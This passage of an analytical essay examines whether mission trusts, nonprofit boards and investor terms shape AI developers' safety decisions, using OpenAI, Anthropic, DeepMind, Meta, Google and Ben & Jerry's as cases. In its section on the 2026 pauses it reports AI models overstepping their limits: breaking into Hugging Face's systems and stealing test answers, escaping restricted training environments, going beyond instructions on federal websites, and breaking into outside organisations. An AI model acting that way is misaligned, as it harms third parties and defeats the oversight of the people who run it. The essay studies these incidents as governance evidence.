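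Some of Anthropic's borrowing would also become more expensive if its revenue grew too slowly. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes up to $42 billion in notes that Anthropic may issue to the chipmaker Broadcom to cover lease payments. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent, and the notes can be converted into shares at 85 percent of the market price. The higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year if the full amount were outstanding. Converting all the notes would give their holders about $49 billion of stock for $42 billion of debt. A safety pause that reduced sales enough could therefore also worsen the terms of Anthropic's debt.

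### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind had less room to bargain than OpenAI or Anthropic because Google owned all of it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after the founders had asked for safeguards as part of the sale. *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (Hodson, 2019) reported that the two sides signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members.

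From about 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, DeepMind's founders sought a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson (2021) described the talks in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, based on people who knew about them. One idea was a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to separate from Google. Under the plan, Alphabet would keep funding the research and get an exclusive licence to use it, but not for purposes such as weapons or surveillance. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for the change.

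In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Hart's account of ownership helps explain why the founders failed. When one company buys another, the buyer gets the residual control rights over both companies' assets. Alphabet already owned everything DeepMind offered to license to it, so under the proposal it would have kept paying for the research while accepting limits on how it used the results. Any internal promise was also weak, because Alphabet controlled both the company that made the promise and the company that would have had to enforce it.

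DeepMind also had no source of money other than Alphabet. It lost 477 million pounds in 2019, its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and that year Alphabet waived a debt of 1.1 billion pounds. DeepMind's researchers could have resigned, and Alphabet's fear of this may be one reason the talks lasted for years. But they would have had to leave the models and computers behind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

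We can't tell from this whether Alphabet's λ is high or low. Alphabet might have refused because it didn't want limits on profitable uses, or because it thought its own managers would look after the technology at least as well. Either way, Alphabet kept the choice of λ, even though DeepMind was famous and researchers like its own were scarce.

### Can a strong developer set its own terms?

Investors have accepted unusual terms from developers because they badly wanted a share of the business. Microsoft invested in OpenAI even though a nonprofit controlled the company and a clause could have ended Microsoft's licence. Amazon accepted non-voting shares in Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier, and sold more shares than planned. The buyers can't outvote the founders or the trust. If investors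 compete this hard to get in, a developer can presumably tell them that it will sometimes delay a release.

Raising money from the public may also make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers. According to UA.News, Anthropic argues that the IPO could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, adding that the listing had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position to keep that promise. Based on the figures above, this is true for a pause of a few months.

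But the theory predicts these friendly terms for a company that is doing well. In Yerramilli's model, managers keep control after good results and lose it after bad ones, so generous terms in a boom are weak evidence of what investors would demand in a slump. Anthropic's results can change quickly. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, though that loss is small for a company with so much cash.

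Investors may also have cared little about votes because they had other protection. Amazon will receive at least $110 billion from Anthropic by 2036 if Anthropic stays solvent, whether or not Amazon has a board seat.

The suppliers do have reason to be patient. At the IPO price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, so either would damage itself by cutting Anthropic off. Broadcom has guaranteed part of a $63 billion financing deal for equipment that Anthropic will lease, and UA.News puts Broadcom's possible liability at about $43 billion. These companies would probably rather renegotiate than provoke a default if Anthropic wanted to pause for three months. During a three-year pause, however, their own shareholders would start to ask what they were getting in return, and Anthropic's cash would be running down.

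The reply therefore seems right for a rich developer that wants a short delay, but much less convincing if the delay is long. It fails for a company in DeepMind's position, which can't look for another investor unless its owner agrees.

### What would show who has the power?

We can infer very little about investors' influence from a lack of open conflict. A developer that never delays a profitable release may be free to delay but not want to, or it may not try because it expects its investors to object. Competition could also explain the lack of delays. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, which could be true even if its investors wouldn't object to slowing down.

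The contracts are better evidence of a developer's bargaining power. A clause that suspended minimum payments during a safety pause would show that the developer was strong enough to negotiate it. The terms Anthropic has disclosed suggest that it has no such clause. It can get out of its commitments to Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier materially breaches the contract, so its own worries about a model would not be enough. The full agreements may contain exceptions that the press has not reported.

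A funding round after a bad year would be a better test than one now. If a developer missed its revenue targets and still raised money without giving up board seats, vetoes or control over release dates, the argument that strong developers set their own terms would be much more convincing. If investors demanded those concessions, that would support Aghion and Bolton's prediction.

If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss the revenue conditions on its Broadcom notes, Broadcom's response would also be useful evidence. Broadcom might waive the higher interest rate for nothing, or ask for something in return, such as larger orders or an earlier release. Records of what directors discussed before the delay would be even more useful, because they would show whether fear of the higher rate had already shortened the delay.

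## Have these structures changed what developers did when safety was costly?

Boards rarely publish their discussions, so outsiders mostly have to judge a developer's governance structure by what the developer did. For each episode, it helps to ask whether profit and safety conflicted, who had the formal right to decide, who actually decided, and what a similar company without the structure would probably have done. A pause in training is poor evidence that a trust or foundation affected the decision if managers chose to pause, or if any sensible company would have paused too.

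### OpenAI's four days without Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. Its six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the president), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist), and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. No investor could appoint or remove any of them. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman then resigned. Stokel-Walker recalls that they publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, reportedly found out minutes before everyone else.

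Over the weekend investors pressed the directors to take Altman back, but the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The same day OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

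The employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. At that price, a 0.001% stake was worth $860,000, but it might have been worth very little if everyone left. Money was probably not the only reason people signed. The directors had given the staff no examples of what Altman had done wrong, many employees admired him, and signing became easier once most of their colleagues had done so.

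Late on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined it, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman left. The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. The share sale later went ahead.

No court overturned the dismissal, and nobody outvoted the directors. They could have refused to give way and kept full legal control of a company with hardly any staff. The employees claimed in their letter that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That may be true in some situations. Here, though, the staff would have rebuilt their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them, so even a director who cared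 only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

This supports the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that employees and suppliers of computing power can overrule a board without having any votes on it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous release, because no release was in dispute. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

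OpenAI's new board commissioned that review and published only a summary, so it isn't conclusive. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account doesn't contradict the finding about trust. Even a cautious board can approve a dangerous model if managers understate the risk, so directors need to be able to trust their chief executive whether or not they object to a particular product.

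OpenAI's structure probably made the dismissal possible. An ordinary company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but an investor as large as Microsoft would normally have had a director on the board, or at least some warning, and might have prevented the dismissal. However, the structure gave OpenAI's directors no way to keep the staff. We don't know whether the staff would have revolted if the directors had shown them a serious flaw in a model and asked for three more months of testing.

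### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, traces what happened to the policy's best-known promise. Anthropic had written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models. It had also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them, though people often treated the promise as unconditional.

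Anthropic loosened its policy before it dropped the pledge to pause. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with a list of safety goals that it called nonbinding, regular reports on risk, and outside reviews in some cases. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

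Profit and safety appeared to conflict here. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, and its new investors expected fast growth. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a different reason, telling TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The research organisation GovAI largely accepted this argument and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, but warned that developers who had copied Anthropic's policy might now retreat from their own commitments too.

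Kaplan's argument can be right even for a company that cares a lot about outsiders. In the delay example, waiting averts an expected harm of 500. Suppose a competitor would release an equally risky model anyway, so that waiting averts only 50:

| | Competitors also wait | A competitor releases anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm that the delay averts | 500 | 50 |
| Change in the company's market value | −5 | −5 |
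| λ needed to choose the delay | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A developer with a λ of 0.05 would promise to wait in the first case and withdraw the promise in the second, even though it cares about strangers just as much in both. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, they all release, even though each might have waited if it could have relied on the others to wait.

The board had the formal right to decide. Earlier versions of the policy required its approval for changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the trustees knew about the rewrite in advance. There is no public record of them supporting or opposing it. They could not have relied on their appointees to block it, because Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board only seven weeks later, when Vas Narasimhan joined on 14 April.

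The trust has gained some powers since then. Under version 3.2 of the policy, it can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* objects that these powers let the trust check models Anthropic has already built, but not decide whether to build the next one. That seems right about the policy, although the trust's directors could raise the question at the board. There is still no known case in which the trustees used any of these powers against management's wishes.

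OpenAI took a similar position under a different structure. In April 2025, while its nonprofit still controlled the whole business, the company said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An ordinary company would probably have allowed itself at least as much leeway. Competition seems to explain Anthropic's change of policy better than anything in its charter does.

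In the same week, however, Anthropic took a loss over a different principle. It refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. In late March a judge blocked the designation and the order to the agencies, but a second designation was still in force in June.

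Managers conducted that dispute in public, and the trust's part in it is unknown. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some money for a principle, but its valuation had risen to $965 billion by late May, so the refusal may have attracted more business than it lost. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that customers reward restraint they can see, such as a public quarrel with the Pentagon, but not cautious decisions during training that they never hear about. If so, a trust would matter most for decisions that get no publicity, which are also the hardest for outsiders to study.

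### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had got onto the internet, and they stole the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research, then reviewed the rest to decide what could safely resume. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

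OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing down one of its models because of such concerns. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its safeguards were good enough.

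OpenAI paused again on 25 September. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* links the pause to incidents that summer in which agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) instead links it to a research model that got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. Three days after the pause, OpenAI said it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

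Anthropic slowed down as well. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

These are the parts that the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are publicly known to have played:

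| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it in public | Known role of the foundation or trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts research after the July break-in | The company | Safety committee oversaw the review and received regular briefings |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks and delays Astra | The company | None disclosed |
| OpenAI pauses training again in September | The company | None disclosed |
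| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Head of safety systems | None disclosed |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments | The company | None disclosed |

The first row is the best evidence that a mission body took part. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to delay a release, oversaw the investigation of the break-in, and managers briefed it on new controls that slowed research. The incident was clearly within the committee's remit, which its chair, Zico Kolter, had described in an interview published by Fortune (2025) as "the entire swath of safety and security issues". But the briefings don't show whether the committee pushed for those controls or only heard about them afterwards. OpenAI's two later posts, on the training pause and Astra's release, don't mention the committee.

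That silence is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing. Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay became public because Elon Musk took OpenAI to court. Without the trial, this list would have included neither request. The committee could have made a similar request about GPT-6.1 Astra, or managers could have held the model back because they expected one.

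The September incidents would explain the second pause on their own, but a change in the committee's membership may also have contributed. Paul Christiano joined the committee and the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September, sixteen days before the pause. The Foundation said that it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano fits that description.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is much more critical of the year. It counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the break-in, and suggests that the committee probably lacks the resources for its job. A company can reorganise its staff without doing less safety work, so the number of dissolved teams is weak evidence that OpenAI did less. Still, no evidence has emerged that the Foundation resisted these changes, even though resisting them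 would have been a cheaper precaution than stopping a training run after an accident.

### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It didn't say how much money it lost. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and other competitors in the third quarter of 2026, partly because Astra was impressive. If he is right, pausing some kinds of training for two weeks and delaying Astra by a few weeks did OpenAI no great commercial harm.

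Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a bigger commercial sacrifice. OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available and expected to stay ahead at least until OpenAI had a version 6.2. OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing and raising money privately. These pressures make the decision especially useful for judging whether a governance structure changes behaviour.

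But a company that cared only about its market value might not have released the model either. In the delay example, a value maximiser waits if it puts the probability of an accident above 10 percent. If its managers had put the risk at 5 percent before July and 15 percent after their own agents attacked another company, the same delay would then have been worth −10 + 0.15 × 100 = +5 to the shareholders. A second break-in might also cost the company more than the first, because customers, courts and Congress would be less forgiving. Businesses may also not pay much for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

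Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the decision to hold back the model a good one in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She was less reassured about the industry. She argued that all the large developers say they want to build AI safely, but they are in a race, there is no settled science for judging when a model is safe enough, and each company weighs the evidence in its own way.

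Anthropic's pause raises the same difficulty. It came six months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, so Anthropic evidently didn't need the promise to stop some of its training. It also didn't need a majority of trust-appointed directors, since Jay Kreps's seat was empty at the time. The pause most likely happened because managers saw a problem and dealt with it.

### Delays at Meta and Google

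Meta and Google are useful comparisons because neither has a mission trust or a controlling nonprofit. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. No other shareholder could have forced him to delay it. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September but at first gave only a restricted group access. Mowshowitz later described Argon as still in its evaluation period.

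Both examples call for some caution. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had reason to show that companies could look after safety themselves. Google may have limited access for several reasons, including a shortage of computing power. Neither company is known to have stopped training its best models for weeks, as OpenAI did, but neither had reported an accident as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

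Even so, a founder with nearly complete control also delayed a model in the same season, which makes it harder to credit the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic with much of the caution.

The US government then asked all of them to adopt some of the same structures. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent company signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

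A board committee can't be more independent than its board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors, so a safety committee could advise him but would probably not last long if it defied him. OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company's shareholders can't replace the committee's members. A committee at Anthropic could include directors the trust elected. The same clause in the accord can therefore have quite different effects at different companies.

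The auditors have a similar weakness. On the morning of the signing, Toner said that auditors whom a company invites voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She wanted the government at least to certify them and the law to protect their access to information. An auditor whose access was protected could also help expose hidden deliberations, for instance by recording whether a committee had asked for a delay and how managers responded.

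### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The longest test of a protected mission is at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger contract created an independent board that largely chooses its own members. The board is responsible for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, although it had to consult the board.

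In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its owner, Unilever, lost money and goodwill over the decision, and several US states' pension funds sold Unilever shares or bonds in response. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local company that already made and distributed the ice cream there, which let the sales continue. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued to stop the deal.

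Each side had a basis in the contract for its position. The board said that the sale damaged the mission and the brand, and Unilever said that it was an operational decision. In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. He thought the Hebrew and Arabic labels planned for the ice cream in Israel made confusion with the original brand less likely. He did not make a final ruling on who had the right to decide, and the two sides reached a confidential settlement that December.

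Despite the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked its public statements about Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. In March 2025 it added a claim that Unilever was removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, over the company's activism, without the consultation the contract required. Unilever denied the accusations. It spun off its ice-cream business at the end of 2025, and the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited Ben & Jerry's board members to nine years of service, which made the long-standing chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible.

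The mission conflicted with the owner's profits in this case, and the board used its powers to defend the mission. Without the contract, Ben & Jerry's would probably never have made the 2021 announcement, or Unilever could have quickly reversed it. The board obtained a delay, publicity and a settlement, but sales in the territories continued, which partly supports Fried and Reiter's poor opinion of the arrangement.

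The comparison with AI developers has limits. The independent board could not hire or dismiss the people who ran the business, whereas the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust elect directors who can. Safety is also a narrower aim than a social mission that covers foreign policy, refugees and student protests. But the dispute shows how a contract of this kind is likely to fail. If one body controls the mission and another controls operations, each will claim authority over decisions that affect both the mission and operations. OpenAI has a milder version of this problem, because its directors must ignore profit on safety questions and nobody has published a definition of a safety question.

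### What else could explain the caution

In the summer of 2026 every leading developer came under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had both seen models escape from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman on 31 July about the security of OpenAI's testing. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

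Some of this pressure reached OpenAI through its structure, because California's attorney general supervises the charity that controls it. If fear of his office made OpenAI more careful, nonprofit control had some effect, even if no Foundation director ever objected to anything. But other officials could investigate any developer, so outsiders can't separate the effect of his supervision from the effect of those possible investigations.

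The government can also stop a model from being offered. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that at least six companies had raised the alarm, including Amazon, whose chief executive took a report of a security flaw to the White House. If this is accurate, Amazon, an investor with no votes at Anthropic, helped take the models off the market without using any power in the charter, and the trust was not involved.

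A pause is weak evidence for any one explanation of it. Suppose that a trust or foundation raises the probability of a developer pausing after a summer like this from 70 to 90 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the structure had this effect or none should, after seeing one pause, raise their estimate that it had the effect from 50 to 56 percent. Three independent pauses would raise it to 68 percent. But the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were not independent, because both companies were influenced by the same incidents, the same officials and each other's announcements.

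The effects of the structures are even harder to separate from those of the founders' own values. People who worry about AI are more likely to put a trust or a nonprofit in charge of their company, and to delay a release without being told to. If Anthropic is more careful than Meta, that could be because of the trust, or because the people who created the trust still run the company. Observers could tell which only if the founders changed their minds or left, and all seven of Anthropic's founders are still there.

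Observers can also underestimate the structures. Managers who know that a committee can stop a release may fix a problem before the committee meets, and the minutes would then show an easy approval. Even a powerful committee could therefore go for years without formally refusing anything, as a useless one could. Comparisons between companies may also become less informative, because if the signatories keep to the White House accord, even developers without a mission trust or foundation will have a board safety committee.
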